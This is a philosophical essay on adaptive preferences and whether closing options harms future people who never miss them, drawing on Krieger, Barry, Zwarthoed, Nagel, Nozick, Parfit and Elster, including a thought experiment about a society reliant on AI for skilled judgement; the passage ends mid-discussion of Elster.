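# Adaptive preferences and the loss of options that future people never miss

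## What does the objection say, and where does it come from?

People tend to want what they can get. Philosophers and economists call a preference adaptive when a person has it because her options are limited and might not have had it otherwise. Such preferences make it hard to judge how well people are doing, since someone who has little and has learned to want little may honestly say she is satisfied. They also complicate the question of what one generation owes the next. What one generation uses up, builds or lets decay determines much of what later generations can do, and also shapes what they will want. If people in a poorer world grow up content with it, anyone who thinks they have lost something has to explain what the loss is.

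Some conclude that they have lost nothing. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Closing an option harms a person only if her life goes worse for it.
2. Her life goes worse only if she feels worse or some preference of hers goes unsatisfied.
3. People who grow up without the option neither want it nor suffer from its absence.
4. So closing the option does not harm them.

An option is something a person could do or become if she chose to. Her option set is all the options open to her at a time, and a generation has an option set too. A person has a preference when she favours one state of affairs over another, and the preference is satisfied when the favoured state comes about. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, as distinct from how useful or admirable the life is.

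Closing an option means making it impossible to pursue, not just unfashionable. In *Neutrality, nature, and intergenerational justice*, Clark (2020) compares a would-be samurai with a would-be birdwatcher in a world without birds. The samurai will have little success today, but she can still make a sword and a shield and try, whereas the birdwatcher cannot even begin.

Premise 1 ties harm to welfare. It fails if people can have a claim to an option even when it would not make their lives go better. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum holds this about certain basic opportunities, and others hold it about the options a person needs in order to run her own life. Premise 2 is a claim about what welfare is, and some theories of welfare allow that a loss nobody feels can be a harm. The social theorist Jon Elster challenges the premise differently, by asking why satisfying a preference should count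 for much when a lack of alternatives produced it. Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and testing it requires evidence on how fully people adapt, whether their reports of contentment are reliable, and whether later generations notice what earlier ones lost. Someone who accepts all three premises, and so the conclusion, may still object to a generation that deliberately raises its children to want less.

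The conclusion follows only on a strict reading of premise 3. A woman who has never seen a forest may have no wish to see one, but her house may flood more often because the forest upstream is gone. She may also be a little more tired than she would have been with woods to walk in, without ever connecting the two. Either would make her life worse by the standard of premise 2, even though she does not miss the forest. Premise 3 must therefore mean that her life contains no more distress, and no less satisfaction, than it would have contained with the option open.

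A natural reply to the argument is that she would be appalled at her life if she had known the alternative. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, gives the argument's defender an answer. Bykvist considers choices that shape the chooser's own preferences, such as that of a man who knows that he will prefer being unmarried if he marries and being married if he stays single. Bykvist argues that how a person would have felt about a life, had he never led it, has no bearing on what he prudentially ought to do. This concerns one person's choice for himself, and applying it to what one generation leaves another is a further step. If that step is sound, the horror that people with forests feel at life without them does not count, because those people do not lead that life.

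Under the same rule, the defender cannot cite the later woman's indifference to forests, because that too is an attitude to a life she has never led. The defender can only compare how satisfied she is with the life she has and how satisfied she would have been with the other one, each judged from within that life. The two may well be equal, and that is enough for the argument. This is its strongest form, because it no longer depends on what anyone misses.

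### Given up, forgotten, never known

An unmissed loss is the closing of an option that the people affected do not want, do not remember or never knew of. These are three different situations, and the argument is stronger in some than in others. Clark's imagined forest can illustrate them. It starts at 100 acres. The community votes to clear an acre for a basketball factory, another the next year for a museum, and so on until 50 acres are left. Each vote is fair, and hardly anyone will pull down a factory to replant trees.

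An old resident who loved the lost half of the forest has since talked herself out of caring about it. Her earlier preference is on record, so a critic can appeal to her own former judgement against her present contentment. Her neighbour walked there as a child and no longer thinks of it. He may have no regret to appeal to, but how he fared when he had the whole forest is at least a fact about him. Their grandchildren never knew the lost acres, so they have no earlier preference or forgotten experience, and a critic can compare their lives only with a life that none of them has led.

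The usual definitions of adaptive preference fit the old resident best. *Future Generations and Concepts of Well-Being* takes the term from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen and explains it as an unconscious change in preferences in light of the available options. The grandchildren's preferences never changed, so they are adaptive only in the wider sense that the grandchildren might have wanted more in a world that offered more. Sen's conclusion still applies to them. If preferences follow circumstances, then what people choose to buy is a poor guide to whether people are better off in one set of circumstances than others are in another.

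### Plastic trees and electronic birds

The argument's best-known origin is in American debates about conservation in the early 1970s. Martin Krieger asked the question in the title of a Berkeley working paper, *What's Wrong With Plastic Trees?* (1971), and returned to it in *Science* in 1973. He guessed that "there is very little wrong with them". He reasoned that society conditions how people experience nature, and that people learn to want rare environments much as they learn to want other things. Krieger suggested that public policy could therefore steer people toward wanting surroundings that will be cheap to provide. This goes further than premise 3, which says only that people will adapt.

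At least one local government tried plastic trees at about this time. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe describes the case in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees*, an essay whose earlier version appeared in 1974. A new culvert under a major boulevard in Los Angeles had left only 11 to 18 inches of soil on the median strip, too little for living trees. County officials decided to install more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs, with factory-made leaves wired to plumbing pipes set in epoxy-coated rock. Vandals tore some of them down, and the planting stopped.

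Danielle Zwarthoed (2016) notes in *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?* that readers have taken Krieger in two ways. On one reading, he makes a serious proposal that follows from preference utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one that best satisfies people's preferences. On the other, which Zwarthoed associates with Eric Katz and Mark Sagoff, the plastic trees reduce that view to absurdity. Both readings rest on the inference that plastic trees are good enough if satisfied preferences are all that matters and people can learn to be satisfied with plastic. They differ over whether to accept that conclusion or reject the premise about preferences.

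Tribe took Krieger at his word and thought him unusual mainly for his candour. In Tribe's account, policy analysts and American environmental statutes already treated the satisfaction of individual wants as the only measure of the good, and took those wants as given. On that view, the case for keeping a wilderness depends on somebody wanting it, and weakens as people find artificial ways to meet the want. Tribe also saw a problem with judging large environmental decisions by people's existing wants, because the decisions themselves change what people want.

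Later writers discuss an example from the British political philosopher Brian Barry. Ned Hettinger's teaching notes, *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, outline Barry's 1997 essay. Barry takes sustainability to mean maintaining the value of some X into the indefinite future, and asks what X is. He first considers the ability of future people to satisfy their preferences, and rejects it. People might learn to find satisfaction in walking on astroturf among plastic trees while electronic birds sing overhead, but if they did not miss the real things, Barry writes, we cannot but believe that "something horrible would have happened to human beings".

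Barry thus takes the absence of longing, the objector's main evidence that nothing is wrong, as a symptom that something is wrong. But in that sentence he states a conviction without giving a reason for it. Someone who holds premise 2 will ask what the horrible thing is, given that everyone concerned feels fine and has what she wants.

The rest of Barry's argument does not quite answer this. He next considers defining X as the chance to live a good life as people today conceive it, but rejects this as presumptuous because future people are entitled to form their own view. He settles on the opportunity to live a good life by their own conception of one. The contented walkers on the astroturf could claim to have that. Barry adds that future people must also have the possibility of a world in which nature is not wholly subordinate to consumer satisfaction. This rules out the astroturf world,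 but the objector can still ask why anyone who does not want that possibility should have it. Barry conceded that the idea of open options needed more work, and Zwarthoed has since tried to develop it with an account of the options that an autonomous life requires.

Before answering, Zwarthoed fixes the conditions of the thought experiment, and each one removes an ordinary ground for complaint:

- Earlier generations, and no meteorite, have wiped out all plants and animals, and nobody can bring them back. The sky, the soil and the seas remain.
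- Future people are materially at least as well off as the middle and upper classes of Western countries are now. Their ancestors may even have destroyed nature in order to make them comfortable.
- Technology has taken over everything that living things did for human survival, with artificial soil stabilisers, carbon sinks and synthetic proteins.
- People can make plastic trees and electronic birds if they like, or computer simulations of fantastic worlds if plastic trees bore them. Their preferences are as fully satisfied as they would have been with the real thing.

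The last two conditions close the gap in premise 3, since nobody's house floods and nobody feels an unexplained lack. Zwarthoed also leaves aside whether a dead world is bad in itself, apart from its effect on anyone, and whether a copy is worth less than an original. She sets aside the non-identity problem too, which is that a choice that determines who is born seems to harm none of those born if their lives are worth living. This problem leads to the same conclusion as the objection, but for a different reason, which would apply even if future people bitterly missed the trees.

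Clark calls Barry's picture the "Horrible World" and stipulates that its citizens live under otherwise just institutions and have an adequate set of options. Zwarthoed leaves this open. Clark's stipulation makes the case harder for anyone who senses an injustice, because they can no longer say that future people have too few options.

The thought experiment assumes that people could come to be satisfied in such a place. Zwarthoed considers a possible reason for doubt, the biophilia hypothesis, which holds that humans are instinctively attracted to living things. If it is true, people's taste for nature can adapt only so far. She reports that the evidence favours the opposite hypothesis, that nature triggers fear and aversion, and that culture and education shape people's liking for it. This is enough to make the thought experiment worth taking seriously, but it falls far short of showing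 that a whole population would be untroubled.

A more practical reply is that nobody knows what future people will want, so it is prudent to leave them many options and raise the odds that one will suit them. Zwarthoed points out that this reply depends on their preferences forming independently of what they inherit. If people will instead come to like whatever they find, leaving them one option is as safe as leaving them a hundred.

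The objection also appears in policy discussions. Legal Planet's *What Economists Don't Get About Our Relationship with Nature* (2015) criticises two economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, who had suggested that people may grow accustomed to a changed climate and be just as happy in it. The economists reasoned that, if so, estimates based on today's desires overstate the cost of climate change, and less abatement may be needed. They added that tastes could also shift the other way and make abatement more urgent. Zwarthoed, in a separate article, describes a more radical consequence. If justice between generations is only about subjective welfare, one generation may use up its resources, provided it teaches the next to have preferences that take few resources to satisfy.

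### A contented person in a society that relies on AI

A generation can also fail to pass on things other than landscapes. Suppose a woman is born into a society that relies on AI for most skilled judgement. AI systems diagnose illnesses, draft contracts, check bridge designs and decide what farmers should sow. She is healthy and comfortable, has friends and pastimes, and would not change places with anyone from an earlier century, but three options are closed to her.

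She cannot do some routine tasks unaided, such as finding her way across a strange city or working out whether she can afford a loan, because nobody taught her how and she has never had to. She cannot earn a living by trained judgement, as doctors and structural engineers once did, because nobody will pay for it. And she cannot help replace the systems her society relies on, because no group of people still knows enough to run the hospitals without them or to build an alternative.

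Some of these options are closed more firmly than others. She might recover the routine skill with some months of practice and a patient teacher, so in that respect she resembles Clark's samurai. Earning a living by judgement depends on other people's willingness to pay, which no effort of her own can guarantee. The last option belongs to her whole generation, and once the knowledge has gone it may be nearly as hard to recover as an extinct bird.

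Her grandparents had all three options and gave them up gradually, and mostly willingly, for convenience. Her parents remember them dimly. She never knew them, and the objection is strongest in her case. Her case still differs from the world of plastic trees, even though the example can stipulate that AI secures survival, as Zwarthoed stipulates of the substitute technology. The ability to replace a system matters most if the system fails or comes to serve its users badly, and a person can live contentedly for decades without wanting that ability or finding out that she lacks it.

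## Can a loss that nobody feels be a harm?

Whether lacking options makes the contented woman's life worse depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three groups.

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, only pain is bad for her in itself, and everything else matters through the pleasure or pain it causes. Hedonism is the best known of the mental-state theories, which hold that only how a life feels from the inside counts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a less familiar one, on which a person does well if she believes she is getting what she wants, whether or not she is right.

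On the preference-satisfaction view, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she prefers, whether or not she knows she has got it. The view therefore allows for losses that nobody feels. If a woman wants her brother to be safe, her preference is frustrated the moment his ship sinks, even if she stays cheerful until she hears the news. Some defenders of the view count the preferences people actually have, while others count the ones people would have if they were better informed, because people often want things out of ignorance.

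On the objective-list view, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. *Future Generations and Concepts of Well-Being* gives skills and knowledge, friendship, health, freedom and dignity as typical examples. Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities is closely related to this view.

According to premise 2 of the objection, a life goes worse only if it feels worse or some preference goes unsatisfied. This combines the first two views and leaves out the third. The table shows how each view applies to the options closed to the contented woman, assuming the AI systems work well enough that she never notices a problem.

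| Closed option | Hedonism | Actual preferences | Informed preferences | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing routine tasks unaided | No loss | No loss | Perhaps a small loss, if she would want a reserve skill | A loss if practical skill is on the list |
| Earning a living by trained judgement | No loss | No loss | Unclear; depends on whether she would want such work once she understood it | A loss if achievement is on the list and nothing else in her life supplies it |
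| Helping to replace the systems | No loss | A loss only if the systems fail her in ways she would mind but never detects | Probably a loss, since she wants what the systems provide and would want a fallback | A loss if control over the conditions of one's life is on the list |

The actual-preference column has an exception. The woman has no wish to replace the systems, but she does want good medical care and a fair price for her house. If the systems begin to serve her a little worse than they could, and nobody is left who can tell, she goes without something she wants and never knows it. A defender of the objection has to rule this out by assuming that the systems will serve her well for her whole life.

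The informed-preference column depends on how much information she gets. She might read an account of how few people could tell whether the hospitals were failing and decide, based on wants she already has, that she would like a fallback. Or informing her might mean ten years' practice as a structural engineer, since nobody fully understands such work from a description. But that would also give her an engineer's tastes. Bykvist argues that attitudes from a life one never leads carry no prudential weight, which would rule those tastes out.

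An objective list theory must explain why each item belongs on the list. *Future Generations and Concepts of Well-Being* relies on the philosopher Christopher Rice's account. Rice holds that a thing benefits someone because it has the essential features of one of several basic goods, and that these goods need not share any further feature that makes them good. Critics may find this explanation thin, but hedonists stop at much the same point when they say that pleasure benefits people simply because it is pleasant.

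Even a list theorist need not count every closed option as a loss. If the list includes achievement, the woman may find enough of it in her garden or her choir that the end of paid professional work is no loss to her. But if the list includes freedom, closing an option may matter even if she would never have taken it up.

### Losses without suffering

The saying that what you don't know can't hurt you rests on a principle often called the experience requirement, which holds that nothing can make a person's life better or worse for her unless it affects her experience. Nagel (1970) argues against this principle in *Death*. Being dead is not unpleasant, so if death is bad for the person who dies, it must be bad because of what it takes away. The experience requirement therefore makes it hard to explain why death is a misfortune.

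Nagel gives the example of a living man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, while others who despise him are polite to his face. He never finds out and never suffers from it, so under the experience requirement nothing bad has happened to him. A defender of the requirement might say that betrayal is bad because people suffer when they discover it. Nagel replies that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because being betrayed is already bad, and that if the discovery were the only bad thing about it, they would have nothing to be unhappy about.

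This is a good argument against hedonism, but it only slightly weakens premise 2 as a whole. The man presumably wants loyal friends, so his betrayers frustrate one of his preferences, and a defender of the objection can agree that they harm him. The contented woman has no such preference about her lost options.

Another of Nagel's cases comes closer. An intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies his remaining desires, and he is free from care. Most people would call this a severe misfortune, chiefly for the man himself, though they do not pity a healthy baby in the same condition. His present feelings and desires cannot explain the difference. Nagel concludes that good and bad fortune befall a person with a history and a set of possibilities, so understanding this man's misfortune requires considering who he was and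 who he could be now.

Defenders of premise 2 still have two answers. A preference theorist can count the preferences the man had before the accident, which surely included keeping his mind. A hedonist can point out that, although Nagel's description rules out suffering, an infant's pleasures are few, so the man's life now contains much less enjoyment than it would have.

### The experience machine

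Robert Nozick's thought experiment in *The Experience Machine* (1974) rules out the hedonist's answer by making the pleasures as great as anyone likes. Nozick imagines that neuropsychologists can stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. She chooses her experiences two years at a time and, while inside, believes that everything is really happening. Nozick expects readers to refuse to enter the machine. He argues that people want to do certain things, not merely have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has long floated in a tank is neither brave nor kind. His third reason is that the machine confines its users to a reality that other people made up.

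Nozick then considers improved machines, including a "result machine" that brings about in the real world whatever its user would have brought about. He finds it most disturbing that these machines live people's lives for them. The contented woman's situation is closer to the result machine than to the tank. Nobody deceives her, and the diagnoses and bridges she relies on are real, but she and her contemporaries have little part in producing them.

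In a later version of the argument, from 1989, Nozick asks what parents would wish for their children. Few would choose a very satisfying life for them if it rested on deceptions they would never detect, such as critics who pretended to admire their work and partners who were secretly unfaithful. Nozick holds that connection with reality is important whether or not anyone desires it, and that people desire it because it is important. He therefore rejects a reading of the argument on which the machine is bad because it fails to give people the reality they want.

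That is an objective-list claim, and anyone who uses the machine against the objection needs it. If the machine were bad only because people want reality, it would be harmless to those who do not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the preference-satisfaction view already implies this about the minority who say they would plug in. The view would imply the same about everyone in a generation that grew up indifferent to reality.

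### How robust is the refusal?

The argument also depends on how we interpret people's refusal to plug in. Most people may value something without its being valuable. At most, its value would be the best explanation of why they value it, and other explanations may work just as well.

In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked participants to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine, and to choose between staying and leaving. According to Rowland (2017), *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, 87 percent preferred to stay when their life outside was that of a prisoner in a maximum-security prison, and half when it was that of a millionaire in Monaco. De Brigard attributed the pattern to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he gives the same explanation and adds aversion to risk.

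The prison result shows little by itself, since someone who valued reality highly might still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The Monaco result is stronger evidence because half the participants turned down a life that was both real and luxurious, so something besides reality and pleasure must have influenced them. That influence may not have been a bias, however. The philosopher Basil Smith argued that people may stay to keep their existing relationships, which *Experience machine experiments*, the report of a later survey, describes as a possibly rational motive. De Brigard's samples were also small. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that only 24 people answered the prison version.

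Weijers tried to remove the bias. When he gave Nozick's original case to 79 first-year students, 66 preferred reality. About a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the case rules out, such as a worry that it might malfunction. A separate group of 77 had to advise a stranger called Boris, who has already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. Of this group, 54.5 percent said he should choose the machine for the rest of his life. Weijers concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories.

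Rowland objected that Boris's life in the machine was also far more enjoyable than his life outside it. Someone can think reality is good for people and still think a large amount of pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore ran the case again with two equally happy lives, and 73 of 81 participants said Boris should choose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses this result because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. That seems too harsh, because Rowland also asked participants to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. But people forced to choose between equally pleasant lives may use reality as a tie-breaker, so the result shows that they give it some weight but not how much. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer also question such comparisons because a real life can do good to others, and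 people may call it morally better without thinking it better for the person who lives it.

In *Red or Blue Pill?*, a study design registered by Gonzalo Arrieta and Lukas Bolte in 2023, participants choose on behalf of someone called Alex, who will receive two economics books. Alex would rather have copies with genuine handwritten notes from the authors than copies with fake notes, but nobody will be able to tell the two kinds apart. Participants decide how much of a surprise bonus to take from Alex so that he gets the genuine notes, both when he will learn which copies he got and when he never will. Arrieta Zefferino's *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* summarises results from this choosing-for-others approach. In those results, 42 percent of participants treated welfare as independent of what the person believes, 29 percent gave weight to both belief and reality, and 22 percent counted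 only belief.

The experience requirement is therefore a minority opinion, though not a negligible one. The objection still stands, because Alex wants the genuine notes. Respondents who protect his interest in them are siding with the preference-satisfaction view against hedonism, but they are not judging the life of someone who doesn't want what she lacks.

De Brigard's finding is also a problem for the objection. The contented woman would not change places with anyone from an earlier century, but if people tend to favour whatever life they already lead, her refusal is weak evidence that her life is as good as the lives people led then. A reader's refusal of the machine is weak evidence for the value of reality for the same reason. Smith's explanation applies to her too, since changing centuries would mean leaving her friends. How far to believe a person's own report of her happiness is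 a separate question, which psychologists have studied in people after serious losses.

### Someone who never had the better state

Nagel's injured man had an adult mind before he lost it. The contented woman never had what she lacks, so her history gives her no grounds for complaint, but what she could have had might. A baby might suffer a brain injury at birth that keeps her in contented infancy for the rest of a long life. She would have no better past, but most people would probably pity her as they pity the injured man, because of what she could have become.

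Nagel admits, however, that not every unrealised possibility is a misfortune and that he has to draw a line. People regard the death of Keats at 25 as tragic, but not the death of Tolstoy at 82. Nagel wonders whether a limitation that is normal for a species can be a misfortune at all. He writes that blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and would be none for a man if humans were naturally blind.

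The woman's case differs from the mole's, although a defender of the objection could argue that she is normal by local standards because nobody in her society can do the things she cannot do. What is universal in one society need not be natural to the species. She has the same kind of brain as her grandparents, and she lacks their skills because of decisions people made within living memory. Unlike the mole, which cannot appreciate sight, she could still learn to read a map.

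Nagel also doubts that a loss is harmless just because it is normal. If everybody inevitably died after six months of agony, the agony would be just as bad even though everyone suffered it. If people normally lived for a thousand years, death at 80 would be a tragedy, and as things are it may just be "a more widespread tragedy". By the same reasoning, if a whole generation lacks an option, that might be a widespread loss rather than no loss at all.

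The cases therefore support the idea that a person can miss out on a good she never had, provided she could have had it, but they do not show that a profession, or the ability to replace an AI system, is a good for someone who wants neither. The baby who never grows up goes without most of what adults value, whereas the contented woman has health, friends and an adult mind, so one can consistently pity the baby and not the woman.

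### Harm as a comparison

Even if the woman's life is worse in some way, it does not follow that anyone harmed her. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off had it not happened. The size of the harm is the difference between two levels of welfare:

harm = (her welfare if the event had not happened) − (her welfare as things are)

Suppose that a school stops teaching children to find their way and manage money unaided, because AI assistants now do both. Ines is already three, so she exists whatever the school decides. Either way, she gets 70 points from enjoying life, on an invented scale of lifetime welfare, and all the preferences she forms are satisfied.

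- For a hedonist, her welfare is 70 with the lessons and 70 without them, and the harm is 70 − 70 = 0. A theorist who counts actual preferences also finds no difference.
- For a list theorist who values practical skill at 10 points, her welfare is 80 with the lessons and 70 without them, and the harm is 80 − 70 = 10.

Under the comparative account, a loss can harm Ines even if she never notices or misses it, but only if the underlying theory of welfare counts the loss as making her life worse.

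On a before-and-after account, an event harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she was before. The school would then not have harmed Ines under either theory, because at three she could neither read a map nor manage money. Anyone who thinks that people cannot lose what they never had may be relying on this account without noticing. It has the unattractive implication that a child who never learns to speak because nobody talks to her is not harmed, since she is no worse off than she was as a baby.

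Whether a loss counts as a harm also depends on the alternative it is compared with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* discusses a version of the comparative account that compares how the person fares with how she would have fared if the agent had not acted with respect to her at all. Had the school ignored Ines completely, it would not have taught her to read a map either, so on this version it fails to benefit her but does not harm her. Much of what one generation leaves undone for the next will look like a failure to benefit on this test, even where the later people plainly had a claim to the benefit.

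The account also measures harm on balance. Suppose that the hours the school saves go to music and play, which raise Ines's enjoyment from 70 to 85. Even for the list theorist, who counts the lost skill as worth 10 points, her welfare is then 85 without the lessons and 80 with them, so she is better off without them. To show that losing an option made someone worse off, we also have to count what she got in exchange.

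### When the choice also changes who is born

Ines was already alive when the school decided, but most people affected by a long-term policy are not yet alive when it is chosen, and for them the comparison may fail altogether. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, starts from the fact that each person grew from a particular egg and sperm. If a person's parents had conceived some months later, they would have had a different child. Policies change whom people meet and when they have children, so they also change who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Erasmus student exchange programme, which, by a 2014 European Commission estimate, may have led to the births of more than a million babies, most of whom would probably not exist otherwise.

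In Parfit's depletion case, a community chooses between conserving certain resources and using them up. Using them up makes people better off for a time but leaves later people much worse off. Suppose that welfare some centuries later would be 85 under conservation and is 60 under depletion, and that a life at 60 is well worth living. By then the two policies have led to entirely different populations, so a person living at 60 could not have had 85. Had the community conserved, she would never have existed. Depletion has therefore not made her, or anyone else alive in her time, worse off than they would have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* says that the responsible choice, here conservation, very probably makes no particular future person better off and instead brings a different, better-off population into existence.

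A society's gradual reliance on AI would have the same effect. It would change where people worked and whom they met, so the contented woman would probably not have existed without it. Her grandparents were already alive when the change began, so the comparative account applies to them without difficulty, though they gave up their options mostly willingly.

The answer differs for her own three options. Her parents and teachers decided after her birth not to teach her to find her way across a city, so their decision can harm her in the same way the school might harm Ines. The knowledge needed to replace the systems may have died out before her parents met. If people had kept it up, she would very likely never have been born, so on the comparative account its loss did not harm her, however valuable it was. Professional work falls between these two cases, because employers and governments continue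 to decide during her lifetime whether to pay for human judgement.

### Replies to the non-identity problem

Some philosophers accept the conclusion and deny that people have any claim against choices that their existence depended on. Most try to avoid it, and each way of doing so has different consequences for unmissed losses.

One response is to change the account of harm. On a threshold account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intergenerational justice defends, an action harms a person if it causes her to fall below a level of well-being she ought to have, or to come into existence below it, even if she is no worse off than she would otherwise have been. Whether the contented woman is harmed then depends on what the threshold measures. She easily meets a threshold based on satisfied preferences, and she also meets one based on basic needs such as food and safety.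 She falls below the threshold only if it includes something like an adequate range of options or the development of her own capacities.

Threshold accounts also miss harms to people who are well off. If a thief steals a rich man's new convertible, the owner stays far above any plausible threshold, but the thief has surely harmed him. The encyclopedia entry therefore counts an action as harmful if it meets either the comparative or the threshold condition. This works for the car owner, who exists with or without the theft. But for people who owe their existence to a policy, only the threshold condition can apply. If the threshold is 60, the policy does not harm later people who live at 65, even if different people would have lived at 85 without it. Many unmissed losses would be of this kind, since contented and comfortable people are likely to be above most thresholds.

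Another approach, which the entry associates with Rahul Kumar, is to say that someone can violate a person's rights without harming her. Future people have no rights yet, but they will when they exist, and present actions can violate those rights. This approach suits unmissed losses in one respect, because a person keeps her rights even if she stops thinking about them. A citizen who has never wished to vote still has a complaint if officials remove her name from the register.

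Many theorists hold that rights protect interests, but the dispute is about whether the contented woman has an interest in an option she does not want. Critics add that a person whose life is worth living would waive the right, since she would rather exist without the option than not exist. Defenders reply that she can be glad to be alive and still have a legitimate complaint about the conditions in which others created her. That reply is harder to defend in the contented woman's case, because not wanting what the right would secure gives her a second reason to waive it.

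The remaining option is an impersonal view, on which an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. Parfit illustrates this with two medical programmes that prevent the same handicap in equal numbers of children. One treats fetuses during pregnancy. The other advises women to wait two months before conceiving and to take a treatment meanwhile, so that different, healthy children are born. Cancelling the first programme for lack of money would be worse for particular children. Cancelling the second would not, but Parfit holds that the reasons against cancelling either are equally strong. University lecture notes titled *Derek Parfit* state the principle behind this view: where the same number of people would live either way, it is bad if those who live are worse off than those who might have lived.

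This principle directly implies that depletion is wrong, since 60 is less than 85. Parfit says in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* that the hardest questions arise when the number of people differs between outcomes. Some ways of adding up welfare across populations lead to the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. Singer, long a prominent preference utilitarian, lost confidence in that view for a related reason. *Future Generations and Concepts of Well-Being* reports that he could not see how a theory based on preferences alone should weigh the good of additional satisfied lives against the strain that more people put on the climate.

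Even when the two populations are the same size, an unmissed loss makes the outcome worse on the impersonal view only if they differ in welfare. In Parfit's depletion case they clearly do, because the later people lack things they want. With unmissed losses, the choice that determines who will exist also helps determine what they will want. A society that keeps human professions going produces people who want to become doctors and engineers, and one that lets them lapse produces different people who want other things. If both populations' preferences are equally satisfied, at 70 points each, a preference theorist has no impersonal reason to favour either, while a list theorist may still rate the first at 85. The two populations' own views would not settle the matter, because each would probably approve of the choice that led to it. Its members would rather exist, and they would have grown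 up wanting what that choice made available.

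## What does Elster think is wrong with sour grapes?

The old resident in Clark's example no longer cares about the woods that the town cleared. If only satisfied preferences matter, the town owed her less as her interest faded, and now owes her nothing. Jon Elster made the best-known attempt to say what is wrong with this reasoning, in an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982) that he revised as a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983).

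The *Sour grapes* chapter opens with La Fontaine's fable of a hungry fox who cannot reach some ripe grapes and says they are sour. Elster asks utilitarians, who measure welfare by satisfied wants, why satisfied wants should be the test of justice when the process that limits what people can have may also shape what they want. For a utilitarian, keeping the fox from the grapes involves no loss of welfare, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he will not get them, so his indifference cannot justify excluding him.

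### Other ways for wants to match options

A person's wants can match her options for several reasons, and Elster does not object to all of them. He reserves the term "adaptive preference" for one mechanism and distinguishes it from five others.

Preferences can also change through learning. Suppose a farm labourer who prefers the countryside moves to the city and comes to prefer it there. He may have found out what city life is like, or he may have resigned himself to it. Elster's test is to send him back. He will go on preferring the city if he learned something, but his old preference will return if he merely adapted. Elster admits that the test is imperfect, because an addict's preference may also persist after going back, and further learning can reverse the effect of earlier learning. The equivalent test for the old resident would be to replant the trees and see whether her love of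 them came back, but that won't happen because nobody is going to pull down the factory.

Elster thinks preferences based on experience should count for more than untried ones, but he sees a drawback in pursuing experience too far. People who grew up alternating years between town and country could make a more informed choice between them, but they would have less character of their own.

In precommitment, a person restricts her own options because of what she already wants, whereas in sour grapes the restricted options shape what she wants. Some people, for example, marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. One can turn into the other, since a couple who married to protect their love may later stay in love only because leaving is hard. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, adds the example of a soldier who asks to be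 sent to the front, perhaps hoping that battle will make him braver. He chooses his constraints and also counts on them to change him.

Manipulation is a third possibility. Rulers benefit when their subjects want little, and the political theorist Steven Lukes wrote that the supreme exercise of power is to get others to have the desires you want them to have. Elster condemns deliberate manipulation but doubts that it explains much contentment. He argues that rulers can rarely produce such attitudes deliberately, and that the benefit to rulers does not explain why the attitudes arise. People adapt because constant frustration is hard to bear, so sour grapes can arise without manipulation.

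Wishful thinking changes what a person believes about her situation, whereas adaptation changes how she values it. A man who fails to get a promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking. If he decides instead that the top job is not worth having, that is sour grapes. As Richard Holton points out in his preface to a later edition of Elster's book, the fable illustrates this difference poorly, because a fox who takes ripe grapes for unripe ones is mistaken about the grapes. A better example would be a fox who knows exactly how sweet the grapes are but has stopped wanting them, so that he makes no mistake and lacks nothing he wants.

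The difference affects how to interpret complaints. *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study of the US Army, found that men were more frustrated about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to excessive hopes, because frequent promotions led everyone to expect one. Elster suggests instead that men may have stopped wanting promotion where it was rare, and that better chances led them to want it again. A utilitarian can dismiss frustration that rests on unrealistic beliefs, but it is much harder to dismiss the frustration of people who have begun to want more. If Elster's explanation is right, the absence of complaints in the other services did not show that the men there had nothing to complain about.

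### The fox and the Stoic

The fifth phenomenon similar to sour grapes is character planning, Elster's term for deliberately changing one's own desires to fit what is possible. Stoics and Buddhists recommend versions of it, and Elster thinks it can be entirely autonomous. It is also the hardest to tell from sour grapes, because both relieve the strain of wanting something out of reach by changing the desire.

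The old resident's preferences could have changed in either way. Suppose she drifted. After the factory opened, she walked in the woods less and less, and when asked, she says they were always damp and full of midges. Or suppose she planned the change. She noticed that grieving for the trees was making her miserable, decided to give her attention to the riverside park instead, and after some years came to love it.

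Elster distinguishes the two stories mainly by process. In the first, a drive to reduce frustration changes her desires without her awareness, and she never wished to change. In the second, she acts on a second-order desire, which is a desire about what to desire. He also expects the results to differ in two respects.

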